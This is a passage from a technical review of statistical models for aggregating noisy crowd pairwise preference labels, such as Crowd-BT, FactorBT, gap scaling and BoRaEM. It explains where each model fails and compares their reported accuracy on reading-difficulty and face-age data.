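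Chen and colleagues also derived a faster version for labels that arrive one at a time, which they use to choose the next query and annotator. It stores each score as a normal distribution and each reliability as a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, rather than storing single values. A new label raises the winner's mean score by the variance of that score times c − p, and lowers the loser's mean score by the variance of the loser's score times c − p. The variance acts as a step size, so uncertain scores move further.

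Each label also updates the annotator's Beta distribution. When an annotator is already trusted, a wrong label on an obvious query lowers their estimated reliability much more than a correct one raises it. Suppose an annotator starts at Beta(10, 1), which has a mean of 0.909, and the two scores are known. If the scores differ by 1, a label that agrees with them raises the mean to 0.914, and one that contradicts them lowers it to 0.899. If they differ by 4, the same labels move it to 0.917 and 0.846.

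### Simulated crowds

Chen and colleagues first tested Crowd-BT on simulated labels, for which they knew the correct ranking and every annotator's reliability. They created 100 items with scores from 1 to 100, drew 400 random pairs, and had ten of 100 simulated annotators label each pair, for a total of 4,000 labels. They drew the reliabilities from Beta distributions with different averages. Accuracy is the share of all pairs of items that the fitted scores put in the right order. For crowds that were mostly reliable, with λ = 0.5 and every η starting at 1, the results were:

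| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 1.7 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 2.8 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 6.9 |

Starting instead from five gold pairs changed these accuracies by at most 0.001, but it made a large difference when most annotators were adversarial.

The gain grows as the average reliability falls, but the crowds with lower averages also vary more in reliability, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.24. In the last crowd, about a quarter of the annotators have a reliability below 0.5, so Crowd-BT can gain from reversing their labels as well as from ignoring spammers. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where weighting helped most in a crowd with a reliable majority and an adversarial minority.

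Both methods were more accurate when the annotators' average reliability was 0.833 than when it was 0.909. More reliable annotators should not produce a worse ranking, so the random draw of pairs and labels probably shifts the accuracies by a point or two. Comparisons between rows are therefore less trustworthy than comparisons within a row, where both methods were tested with the same kind of crowd.

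In a second simulation, again with an average reliability of 0.667, the researchers compared the estimated reliabilities with the true ones. The correlation was at least 0.945 in every setting they tried.

These simulations make Crowd-BT's task easier than it would be with real annotators. Each simulated annotator gives the correct label with a fixed probability η, regardless of the gap between the items' scores, so someone with η = 0.9 orders items scored 50 and 51 as accurately as items scored 1 and 100. Under Crowd-BT's likelihood, the same person would be right only 68.5% of the time at a gap of 1. In effect, the simulation includes the flips but not the Bradley-Terry noise, so every query clearly tests the annotator. Real people find close queries harder, so their mistakes are weaker evidence about their reliability.

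### The reading-difficulty study

For a test with real people, Chen and colleagues used 491 documents to which experts had assigned a reading level from 1 to 12, matching American school grades. They recruited 624 annotators in the United States and Canada through CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform. For each comparison, an annotator saw passages from two randomly chosen documents and picked the one harder to read and understand. Each annotator could contribute at most 40 judgments, which kept a few prolific people from dominating the data. The team collected 12,728 comparisons, about 20 per annotator.

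The researchers compared Crowd-BT, with every η starting at 1, with three other methods. One was plain Bradley-Terry. Another took a majority vote on each query and fitted Bradley-Terry to the winners. The third, Variance-BT, expresses differences between annotators as differences in the spread of their errors. Accuracy is the share of document pairs with different expert levels that a method put in the right order:

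| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then Bradley-Terry | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.676 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| Variance-BT | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.669 |

Crowd-BT was the most accurate method at every setting, but at λ = 1 it beat plain Bradley-Terry by only 1.6 percentage points. A modest gain is expected here because the researchers knew that the annotators on this task were fairly good. Majority voting did worse than plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores reliability, probably because majority voting discards the margin, counting both a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote as a single win.

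The fast version of Crowd-BT reached an accuracy of 0.682, against 0.672 for TrueSkill, a Microsoft rating system that also processes results one at a time but does not model annotators. This gain is large relative to the standard deviation of 0.002 across 50 random orderings of the labels. But plain Bradley-Terry also reached 0.682 when fitted to all the labels at once, so the fast version's shortcuts lost about as much accuracy as its reliability estimates added.

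Chen and colleagues gave no margin of error for their main comparison, but a later rerun supports the result. Shejole and colleagues used a version of the same data with 472 documents and 11,763 comparisons, and found an accuracy of 70.0% for Crowd-BT and 68.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. Crowd-BT came first among the eight methods they tested, ahead of their own. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on one implementation, though it can't show that the gain would recur with new annotators or documents.

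The evidence that Crowd-BT ranks first is weaker than the evidence that it beats plain Bradley-Terry. Bugakova and colleagues found that their model, which also accounts for habits such as always choosing the first passage, was more accurate than Crowd-BT on these data, but in the rerun their model scored about half a percentage point lower.

The dataset also suits Crowd-BT because it has about nine labels per query, based on the 1,424 distinct queries that Bugakova and colleagues counted. The scores used to judge an annotator therefore rest on many other people's opinions of the same passages. Most language-model preference data has a single label per query, which gives much weaker grounds for judging an annotator's reliability.

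Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the 624 annotators were perfect, although the best method ordered only 70% of document pairs correctly. This is less surprising because an annotator can contradict some of the fitted scores and still get a reliability of 1. The best-fitting η is exactly 1 whenever the average of 1/p over an annotator's labels is at most 2, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. For example, an annotator who judges 20 queries with a score gap of 1 and contradicts the fitted scores on five of them has an average of 1.96, so their estimated reliability is 1.

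A label that contradicts a large gap, such as 4, has a 1/p of 55.6. The annotator would then need at least 54 further labels to bring the average down to 2, but the study's limit was 40. An estimate of exactly 1 in this study therefore means that the annotator never contradicted so large a gap, though they may have contradicted many small ones.

Chance also affects the estimates when each annotator gives only 20 labels. An annotator whose true reliability is 0.9, judging 20 queries with a known gap of 1, would receive an estimate of exactly 1 about 36% of the time. A spammer would receive the same estimate about 2% of the time.

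## Where does Crowd-BT fail?

The reading-difficulty study was a favourable case for Crowd-BT. Under other conditions Crowd-BT can do worse than plain Bradley-Terry, and in one case it returns almost exactly the reverse of the correct ranking.

### A crowd that is mostly wrong

Crowd-BT fits the labels equally well if the sign of every score is reversed and every η is replaced with 1 − η, because this only swaps the two terms of the likelihood. The virtual item doesn't break this tie. If its score is 0, each real item adds λ[log σ(r(i)) + log σ(−r(i))] to the objective, which is the same for a score of 3 as for a score of −3. Which of the two solutions the fit reaches therefore depends on the starting values.

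The simulations by Chen and colleagues included crowds in which good annotators were not in the majority. The accuracies were:

| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, every η starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

In the last two rows, the all-ones start led to a reversed ranking. Its accuracies of 0.109 and 0.122 are close to 1 − 0.897 and 1 − 0.878. Crowd-BT did worse than plain Bradley-Terry here because it refined a pooled ranking that was already backwards.

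The all-ones start probably succeeded in the top row by luck. An evenly balanced crowd favors neither the correct ranking nor its reverse. In this draw, the pooled ranking happened to score 0.542, slightly better than chance, and Crowd-BT amplified that advantage. If the pooled ranking had scored 0.46, Crowd-BT could have ended near 0.15.

The fast version has the same weakness. At an average reliability of 0.333, its accuracy, averaged over the course of labelling, was between 0.20 and 0.25 when annotators were assumed to be good, and between 0.79 and 0.83 when they were first tested on five gold pairs. At an average reliability of 0.5, accuracy was erratic even with gold pairs, ranging from 0.38 to 0.68 depending on how much emphasis the algorithm placed on testing annotators.

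Even Shejole and colleagues, who count the need for gold pairs as a drawback, ran Crowd-BT without them, starting every η at 0.7. They also report that starting at η or at 1 − η gives identical results. The two starting points do give the same likelihood, but they should give opposite rankings unless the software reverses one afterwards.

A developer can also rule out the mirror-image solution by fixing one trusted annotator's η above 0.5, since that solution requires it to be below 0.5. A prior that favours reliable annotators works too, but it assumes that annotators tend to be reliable, which the comparisons alone can't establish.

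### Several peaks even with known reliabilities

Crowd-BT's objective can have several local peaks even when every annotator's reliability is known. The gradient of a label's log-likelihood with respect to the gap Δ is c − p, where p = σ(Δ) and c is the label's credibility. Credibility is itself a logistic function of the gap:

c = σ(Δ + log(η / (1 − η))).

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the second derivative is

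d² log P / dΔ² = c(1 − c) − p(1 − p).

In plain Bradley-Terry, c is always 1, so the first term is zero and the second derivative is negative everywhere, which rules out separate peaks. In Crowd-BT, the second derivative is positive whenever c is closer to one half than p is. For an annotator with η = 0.9, this happens when a label contradicts a gap of more than about 1.1, which is also where the label's weight starts to fall.

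Suppose two items have well-established scores of 5 and −5, and a new item X has two conflicting labels from annotators with η = 0.9: it beat the item at 5 and lost to the item at −5. Plain Bradley-Terry puts X at 0. In Crowd-BT, with the virtual item at 0 and λ = 0.1, the objective has two peaks, at about 7 and −7, with a low point at 0. At each peak, the model fits one label and treats the other as a reversal. More labels on X would usually resolve the ambiguity, but until then X's place in the ranking depends on where the optimiser started.

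The fast version also uses this second derivative to update the variance of each score, so a surprising label can increase the variance. For example, if both scores have a variance of 1 and differ by 2, a confirming label from an annotator whose reliability has a Beta(10, 1) distribution lowers each variance to 0.91, while a contradicting label raises it to 1.14.

Local peaks may matter less in practice than in theory. Shejole and colleagues ran Crowd-BT on FaceAge, a dataset of 250,249 judgments about which of two faces looks older. They varied the shared starting reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that performance stayed largely stable. But FaceAge has about 55 judgments for each image, which means few scores depend on a couple of conflicting labels.

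### Too few labels from each person

For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, 40 queries with known answers give an estimate of η with a standard error of 0.06, and three queries give one of 0.23. Crowd-BT has less to go on, because it doesn't know the answers and many of its queries are close. If the scores are known exactly, the standard errors for η = 0.8 are:

| Labels from the annotator | Answers known | All reward gaps 3 | All reward gaps 1 |
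|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

With a standard error of 0.60 for a quantity between 0 and 1, three labels on close queries reveal almost nothing about the annotator. If the gaps are around 1, even 40 labels, the most anyone could give in the reading study, are too few to tell an excellent annotator from a mediocre one.

Crowd-BT uses these estimates as if they were exact. Even if the correct answers were known, an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 would get at most one of three queries right about 10% of the time. Crowd-BT would then estimate their η at one third or less and reverse their labels. One spammer in eight would get all three right and be estimated as perfectly reliable.

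The objective pulls uncertain scores towards the virtual item but has no similar term for uncertain reliabilities. A prior on the reliability η adds one. If an annotator starts at Beta(10, 1), as in the fast version, and gets one of three known answers right, their estimated reliability falls only to 0.79. The drawback is that a spammer with the same record also gets an estimate of 0.79.

When there are too few labels, estimating annotator reliability can reduce accuracy overall. In simulated crowds without adversarial annotators, Shejole and colleagues found that Crowd-BT ranked items less accurately than plain Bradley-Terry when comparisons were scarce. They generated the labels from a different reliability model than the one Crowd-BT assumes, which put it at some disadvantage, but their own method was also less accurate than plain Bradley-Terry in those conditions.

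### One reliability for every query

Zhang and Kashima (2021) object in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* that Crowd-BT gives an annotator the same reliability whatever the query. Each annotator's η is indeed fixed, but the model already treats a label as less credible when it contradicts a large reward gap. The objection still holds for the error rate, which never falls below 20% for an annotator with η = 0.8, however large the gap. This annotator picks the worse item 36% of the time at a gap of 1, 23% at a gap of 3 and 20% at a gap of 6.

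Crowd-BT's constant floor on each annotator's error rate suits people who sometimes click without looking or misread the question, but not careful annotators who lack skill. For example, a reader who can't tell a fifth-grade passage from a sixth-grade one will rarely confuse a first-grade passage with a twelfth-grade one.

An annotator who perceives every gap as half its true size picks the better item with probability σ(Δ/2), and so is wrong 38% of the time at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 6. With plenty of labels, Crowd-BT would estimate this annotator's η at about 0.77 if all their queries had a gap of 1, and at about 0.95 if all had a gap of 6. Two equally skilled annotators can therefore get different reliability estimates because one received harder queries. If the estimate of 0.77 carries over to the gap-6 queries, Crowd-BT predicts a 24% error rate on them instead of 5%, and so gives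 those labels too little weight.

Reliability can vary by subject as well as by difficulty. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the same person may know some parts of a task much better than others. For example, an annotator might have a reliability of 0.95 on programming questions and 0.55 on medical ones. If they label equal numbers of each and all the gaps are large, Crowd-BT estimates a single η of about 0.75.

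When two items have equal scores, Crowd-BT weights a label's update to the score gap by η − 0.5. This person's programming labels should have a weight of 0.45 and their medical labels 0.05, but Crowd-BT gives both 0.25. As a result, the medical labels count five times as much as they should, and the programming labels count just over half as much as they should.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each annotator a separate parameter for every category of prompt. This describes expertise better, but the method assumes the parameters are known, and estimating them is the hard part. If an annotator's 40 labels are spread evenly over five categories, each estimate rests on eight labels, and at a reliability of 0.8 its standard error is 0.14 even when the right answers are known. Separate parameters are only practical when annotators label a lot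 or the developer can test their expertise in advance.

### Biases that annotators share

Crowd-BT assumes that annotators reverse their labels independently of one another and of how the interface presents the items. Real annotators may lean towards the item on the left, or towards a familiar page design. Bugakova and colleagues object that Crowd-BT treats such people as random, with an η near 0.5, and so learns nothing from their answers. Their alternative, FactorBT, separates an annotator's judgment of the items from the pull of irrelevant features:

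P(A preferred to B) = σ(γ) σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − σ(γ)) σ(x · b).

Here σ(γ) is the chance that the annotator judges the items themselves. Otherwise, the answer depends on x, a list of features the developer suspects of distracting people, and on b, which describes how strongly each feature attracts this annotator. Each entry of x is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. For screen position, its entry is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when A is on the right.

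Suppose an annotator judges the items 70% of the time and otherwise clicks left. If they pick the right-hand item, they must have been judging. When the two items have equal scores, FactorBT therefore gives a right-hand pick the full Bradley-Terry weight of 0.5 and a left-hand pick only 0.27. If the interface shuffles positions, Crowd-BT estimates this annotator's reliability η at 0.85 and gives either pick a weight of 0.35.

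Telling the two cases apart makes the labels only about 10% more informative on such a query, so shuffling positions separately for each annotator removes most of the harm from position bias without a new model.

Crowd-BT is more likely to fail when the same bias pushes several annotators towards the same item. If everyone sees the items in a query in the same order, people who always click left agree with one another on every query, and Crowd-BT can wrongly rate them as reliable. Bugakova and colleagues took the reading-difficulty data and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real worker. They report that only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable, and the simulated workers' agreement with one another may explain why Crowd-BT's did not.

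They also ran two tests on comparisons of search results from Yandex, where they worked. In one, workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won. Workers may have favoured Yandex because it ran the crowdsourcing platform and they could guess the search engine from the design. As the researchers added workers who always clicked left, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry kept Google ahead throughout. Crowd-BT did not, so in this case estimating reliability was worse than ignoring it, as plain Bradley-Terry does.

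In the other test, Yandex's results were better because the researchers had altered the query they gave Google. Half of the added workers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both got the right answer, and Crowd-BT looked more stable. The researchers say this case needs further study. The design may partly explain the result, since workers who always chose Yandex were always right.

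FactorBT's advantage is not well established. In the later rerun on the reading data, without added spammers, it scored slightly below Crowd-BT. Shejole and colleagues also added spammers to these data, but they contradict themselves about the outcome, first listing FactorBT among the robust methods and then among those whose performance dropped sharply.

Bugakova and colleagues' own simulation has a similar problem. They report a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated scores but a ranking accuracy of 0.51, barely above chance. With a correlation that high, about 87% of pairs would normally be in the right order, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

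FactorBT can ignore an adversarial annotator's judgments but, unlike Crowd-BT, can't reverse them, because σ(γ) can't be negative. It also corrects only for features that the developer listed.

BARP, short for Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons, handles favouritism towards a group of items, such as photographs of women. It gives each annotator a bias θ, which is added to the score of every item in the group:

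P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ(g(A) − g(B))),

where g is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. The bias cancels when both items belong to the group or neither does. BARP has no parameter for carelessness. In the tests by Shejole and colleagues, it ordered 79.08% of pairs correctly on FaceAge and 68.19% on the reading data, against 79.01% and 68.04% for plain Bradley-Terry.

BARP can't recover a bias that everyone shares, because raising the scores of all items in the group by 1 and lowering every annotator's θ by 1 leaves every probability unchanged. The labels can show that one annotator favours the group more than another does, but they can't distinguish favouritism shared by the whole crowd from a real difference in quality. Gold pairs that compare items inside the group with items outside it can. Crowd-BT has no term for group bias, so it adds the crowd's shared favouritism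 to the scores.

### Items that nobody has compared

The original Crowd-BT stores a separate score for each document, so it can't give a new document a meaningful score until annotators have compared it with others. In the reading study, each document appeared in about 52 judgments. Collecting that many is practical for a few hundred documents, but not for every new reply a chatbot produces.

This limit is the easiest to remove. A neural network can compute the rewards, as Zhang and Kashima show with clips of Atari games. Their network scores each step and averages the scores over the clip. In preliminary experiments it tended to produce very large rewards, so they kept a version of Crowd-BT's pull towards zero.

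Crowd-BT's reliability estimates fail if a flexible reward network memorises the training labels. The network then gives each label a Bradley-Terry probability p of at least 0.5, so the average of 1/p is at most 2 for every annotator. Under that condition, Crowd-BT sets an annotator's reliability η to exactly 1. Even spammers would be rated fully reliable, and the model would reduce to plain Bradley-Terry. The reliability estimates are informative only if the network fits the general pattern in the labels without also fitting individual mistakes.

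### Judging the person instead of the label

An annotator's care can change within a session. Someone who gives 30 careful labels with a reliability of 0.95 and then clicks at random ten times has an average reliability of about 0.84. On a query with equal scores, Crowd-BT would give all 40 labels a weight of about 0.34, when the first 30 should get 0.45 and the last ten zero. Random clicks that contradict large score gaps do little damage because their credibility falls, but the model can't distinguish them from careful labels on close queries.

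Crowd-BT indirectly uses co-labels, the labels other annotators gave the same pair, to judge a label, although Zhang and Kashima's other objection is that it doesn't. If nine annotators pick A and one picks B, the nine labels widen the gap between the two scores in A's favour, which makes the tenth label less credible. This works well when each item has its own score in a table and there are few other comparisons.

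Crowd-BT fails when the reward network can't represent the difference that annotators noticed. Suppose nine of ten annotators prefer reply A because reply B contains a factual error, but the network can't detect the error and gives both replies the same reward. Each label's credibility then equals its annotator's reliability, η. If every annotator has a reliability of 0.8, the lone vote for B keeps a credibility of 0.8, even though nine equally reliable people disagreed with it.

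This happens because Crowd-BT assumes that each label has its own "true preference", drawn separately even when several labels concern the same query. Once the gap is known, one person's answer therefore gives no information about another's. If the query instead has one right answer, and A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, the lone vote has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of being correct. Which assumption is better depends on whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ.

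Zhang and Kashima replace η with a separate reliability for each label, which a second network computes from the annotator, the other labels on the same query and the current reward gap. They also point out that when the reward network needs training on many different clips, a limited budget leaves few labels per query, so the second network has few other labels to use.

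## What changes if reliability scales the reward gap instead of flipping the label?

Crowd-BT's constant error rate suits a careless annotator better than an unskilled one, who makes most of their mistakes on close queries. The gap-scaling model describes the unskilled annotator. It multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's reliability before applying the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

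An annotator with reliability β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with β = 0.5 perceives every reward gap as half its size. β is 0 for a spammer and negative for an adversarial annotator. Crowd-BT's η is a probability, but β can exceed 1 for someone who errs less often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

### Where the two models part ways

At β = 1, 0 and −1, the gap-scaling model gives exactly the same probabilities as the label-flip model with η = 1, 0.5 and 0. For annotators in between, the two models nearly agree on close queries if β = 2η − 1, but they separate as the gap grows. These are the error rates for η = 0.8 and β = 0.6:

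| Reward gap | Label-flip error | Gap-scaling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 36% | 35% |
| 3 | 23% | 14% |
| 6 | 20% | 3% |

Each model misestimates the reliability of annotators who behave as the other model assumes. If an annotator perceives half of every reward gap, the gap-scaling model gives them a β of 0.5 on any mix of queries, but Crowd-BT's estimate depends on how close the queries are. If an annotator instead reverses 20% of their answers at random, the gap-scaling model estimates β at 0.57 when all the gaps are 1 and at 0.23 when they are all 6. If it estimates a careless annotator's β mainly from easy queries, which have large gaps, it will therefore give their labels on close queries too little weight.

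The models also disagree about surprising labels. In the gap-scaling model, a label that contradicts a gap of size g moves the rewards with weight βσ(βg), which keeps rising with g. In Crowd-BT, the weight peaks and then falls towards zero. For η = 0.9 and the matching β of 0.8:

| Size of the contradicted gap | Weight in Crowd-BT | Weight under gap scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.666 |
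| 4 | 0.124 | 0.769 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.799 |

Careless clicks on obvious queries therefore distort the rewards under gap scaling much as they do under plain Bradley-Terry, with β reducing the effect only slightly. The only way to reduce it further is to lower the annotator's β, which weakens all of that person's labels. But if a few bad labels created the large gap, correct labels can undo it quickly under gap scaling and hardly at all under Crowd-BT.

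Gap scaling is easier to fit because, with the reliabilities fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so it doesn't have the separate peaks where fitting Crowd-BT can get stuck. It is also concave in the reliabilities when the rewards are fixed, but not in both together. The sign-reversal symmetry remains, and gap scaling adds an ambiguity of scale, because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the likelihood unchanged. The modeller has to fix the scale by convention, so a β of 0.5 is meaningful only relative to other annotators' values.

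### Noisier perception instead of reversed answers

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) derives the gap-scaling model from the errors in perceived reward that underlie the Bradley-Terry model. It divides each annotator's errors by that person's reliability, so more reliable annotators perceive the rewards more precisely. Gumbel-distributed errors give the gap-scaling formula exactly, and Gaussian errors give a version of the Thurstone model. An adversarial annotator perceives a constant minus the reward, which has the same effect as a negative reliability.

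Their main objection to Crowd-BT is that it adds a second source of error, the reversal, to the errors of perception that Bradley-Terry already includes. As a result, they argue, Crowd-BT can't easily be extended to annotators who rank several items at once. Gap scaling extends directly to rankings, because it assumes the annotator sorts all the items by perceived reward. This difference matters for language-model data in which annotators rank four to nine replies. The objection is weaker as a claim about people, since real annotators do misread instructions and click the wrong button.

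Jin and colleagues fit the model by alternating gradient steps on the scores and the reliabilities, starting with equal scores and every reliability at 1. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that depends on the amount of data. The proof requires a starting point close to the true values, and they leave a method guaranteed to find one for future work.

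In their simulations, nine annotators compared 20 items whose scores lay between 0 and 1. Three annotators were accurate and six were poor, with a reliability of 0.25 in the results below. Each annotator supplied about 152 labels. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs:

| Crowd | Reliability of the accurate three | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Gap scaling |
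|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial annotators | 2.5 | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| No adversarial annotators | 10 | 0.812 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| One third adversarial | 2.5 | 0.323 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| One third adversarial | 10 | 0.485 | 0.934 | 0.933 |

Both reliability models beat plain Bradley-Terry by a wide margin but barely differ from each other, even though the researchers generated the labels from the gap-scaling model. The largest difference, 0.024, is in the one setting where Crowd-BT's results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.169, against 0.059 for gap scaling). A single reversed ranking among the 100 runs would produce about as much variation as Crowd-BT showed.

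The longer version of the paper, released under the same title (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), repeats the simulation with different amounts of data. With about 76 labels per annotator and every annotator's reliability set to 2.5, plain Bradley-Terry reached 0.820, gap scaling 0.807 and Crowd-BT 0.803. Estimating nine reliabilities that were all the same therefore lowered accuracy slightly for both gap scaling and Crowd-BT.

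The results on real labels are just as close. On the reading-difficulty data, tau was 0.376 for gap scaling, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.347 for plain Bradley-Terry. Jin and colleagues also asked 199 Mechanical Turk workers to judge which of two countries had more people. Each worker judged 16 pairs drawn from a set of 15 countries. Tau was 0.790 for gap scaling, 0.771 for Crowd-BT and 0.752 for plain Bradley-Terry. Fifteen countries make 105 pairs, so putting one more pair in the right order raises tau by 0.019, which is gap scaling's entire lead over Crowd-BT on these data. All these figures are each method's best result over several regularisation strengths.

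### BoRaEM, one step at a time

Shejole and colleagues' method, BoRaEM, fits the same gap-scaling model by EM. The name comes from "Boltzmann-rational", another term for choices that follow the gap-scaling formula.

The logistic function makes direct fitting awkward because setting its derivatives to zero gives equations with no closed-form solution. BoRaEM avoids this by adding a hidden positive number ω to each label. Write ψ for the scaled gap, β(r(winner) − r(loser)). If ω follows a Pólya-Gamma distribution, a family that statisticians designed for this purpose, then

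σ(ψ) = ½ e^(ψ/2) × the average of e^(−ωψ²/2) over ω.

If ω were known, the log-likelihood of the label would be ψ/2 − ωψ²/2 plus a constant, which is quadratic in ψ and so easy to maximise.

The E-step replaces each unknown ω with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(ψ/2) / (2ψ), or ¼ when ψ is 0.

This weight is 0.25 when the scaled gap ψ is 0, 0.19 when it is 2 and 0.12 when it is 4. The weight is the same for ψ and −ψ, so it depends on how clear the query should be to that annotator, not on whether the label is surprising.

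The M-step holds these weights fixed and alternates between reliabilities and rewards. Write d for r(winner) − r(loser), which is negative when the label contradicts the current rewards. Each annotator's new reliability is

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where both sums run over that annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator with a provisional β of 0.8 has agreed with gaps of 2 and 3 and contradicted a gap of 1. The values of d are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. The weights are 0.208, 0.174 and 0.237, so Σκd² is 2.63 and the new β is 4 / 5.26 = 0.76. With the rewards fixed, repeated rounds settle at about 0.73.

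The sign of the estimate depends only on whether the reward gaps the annotator agreed with add up to more than the gaps they contradicted. An annotator who agrees with gaps of 2 and 1 and contradicts a gap of 3 has a Σd of 0, so BoRaEM rates them as a spammer. Crowd-BT gave the same three labels an η of 0.59, slightly better than chance. A mistake on an obvious query lowers an annotator's estimated reliability more under gap scaling than under label flipping.

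For the rewards, each label pulls the gap between its two items towards 1/(2κβ), with weight κβ². A negative β makes that target negative, which reverses the label, and a β of 0 removes the pull. Finding the rewards that best satisfy all the pulls is a weighted least-squares problem, which BoRaEM solves as a system of linear equations, H r = b:

- The diagonal entry of H for an item is the sum of κβ² over all its comparisons.
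- The off-diagonal entry for two items is minus the sum of κβ² over the comparisons between them.
- The entry of b for an item is half the sum of β over its wins, minus half the sum of β over its losses.

For example, suppose four annotators with β = 1 judge the same two items and three prefer A. Starting from equal rewards, the first round gives a reward gap of 1, and the next two give 1.08 and 1.10. The Bradley-Terry answer is log 3, or about 1.10.

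After each round, BoRaEM shifts the rewards to average zero and rescales them to a typical size of 1, adjusting the reliabilities to compensate. It starts with every reward at 0 and every β at 0.8, which again assumes a mostly reliable crowd. The published pseudocode updates the reliabilities first, but when all rewards are equal the formula returns only zero or an undefined value, so an implementation that starts this way has to update the rewards first.

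Unlike Crowd-BT, BoRaEM also adds a prior that pulls each annotator's reliability towards zero. At its default strength, the prior adds 1 to Σκd², which lowers the first update in the example from 0.76 to 0.55. An annotator with few labels therefore starts out with a reliability closer to a spammer's than to a trusted annotator's.

### What BoRaEM's theorem guarantees

Shejole and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for lacking theoretical guarantees, but their own guarantee is narrow. They treat the M-step as recovering a table with one row per annotator and one column per item. Each row is the same list of rewards multiplied by that annotator's reliability, and each label measures the difference between two entries in a row. Their theorem shows that if the labels measure such tables evenly enough, every local optimum of the M-step is within a bounded distance of the global one. Standard results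 for EM also show that no round lowers the likelihood and that the estimates approach a stationary point.

That distance is to the best solution of the current step, and the theorem does not bound how far the final rewards are from the true ones. The stationary point could be a poor local optimum or the correct ranking reversed. The bound also grows as the labels become harder to explain with one shared list of rewards, so it is loosest for the noisy labels the method is meant to handle.

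The assumptions are also far from the conditions in which anyone would use BoRaEM. They require all rewards to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even an annotator with β = 1 picks the better item at most 55% of the time. BoRaEM itself rescales rewards to a typical size of 1, which violates this bound.

The theorem requires the number of comparisons to be at least on the order of the number of annotators times the number of items. For the face comparisons in FaceAge, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. The proof also multiplies the product by a large constant. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method may still work with fewer comparisons, but the theorem doesn't explain its results on these data.

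The proof also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Each annotator can therefore compare fewer distinct pairs than there are items, but the sample condition requires the average annotator to make many times more comparisons than that. The two assumptions are practically incompatible when pairs are drawn at random.

### BoRaEM against Crowd-BT

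The tests are more informative than the theorem. Accuracy here is the percentage of item pairs in the right order:

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty | Seconds on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 | 0.9 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 | 138 |
| Gap scaling, fitted as Jin and colleagues propose | 79.20 | 69.53 | 83 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 | 6.6 |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM beats Crowd-BT by 0.04 percentage points, and all the reliability models improve on ignoring reliability by about 0.2 points or less. There was little room for improvement because the dataset's creators had already removed spammers by testing annotators on faces with large age differences. Real age also determines the correct answer, so no model of the annotators can fix the pairs in which the younger person looks older.

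On the reading data, Crowd-BT leads by 0.43 points, although Jin and colleagues found gap scaling slightly ahead on almost the same labels. Differences this small seem to depend on the implementation and regularisation, so neither result shows which model describes readers better. BoRaEM has a clear advantage in speed, running about 21 times faster than Crowd-BT on FaceAge and 10 times faster on the reading data.

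Shejole and colleagues also added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44% of the workforce. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side, some gave inverted answers, and one test mixed all three. The gap-scaling methods stayed the most accurate throughout, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry's accuracy dropped sharply. Crowd-BT also did well on the reading data. These results support modelling reliability in general more than gap scaling in particular. The spammers never formed a majority, so the tests don't cover the case in which the whole ranking reverses.

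The most useful difference appeared when each annotator gave few labels. The researchers divided 25,000 simulated comparisons of 200 items among 500 to 8,000 annotators, so the average fell from 50 labels per person to about three. Every method lost accuracy, but Crowd-BT fell much faster than BoRaEM, which stayed fairly stable. In another simulation, with 500 annotators and 100 items, BoRaEM performed better than Crowd-BT when there were fewer than 4,000 comparisons, or eight per annotator. BoRaEM's prior towards zero probably explains much of this, and a developer could add a prior to Crowd-BT too.

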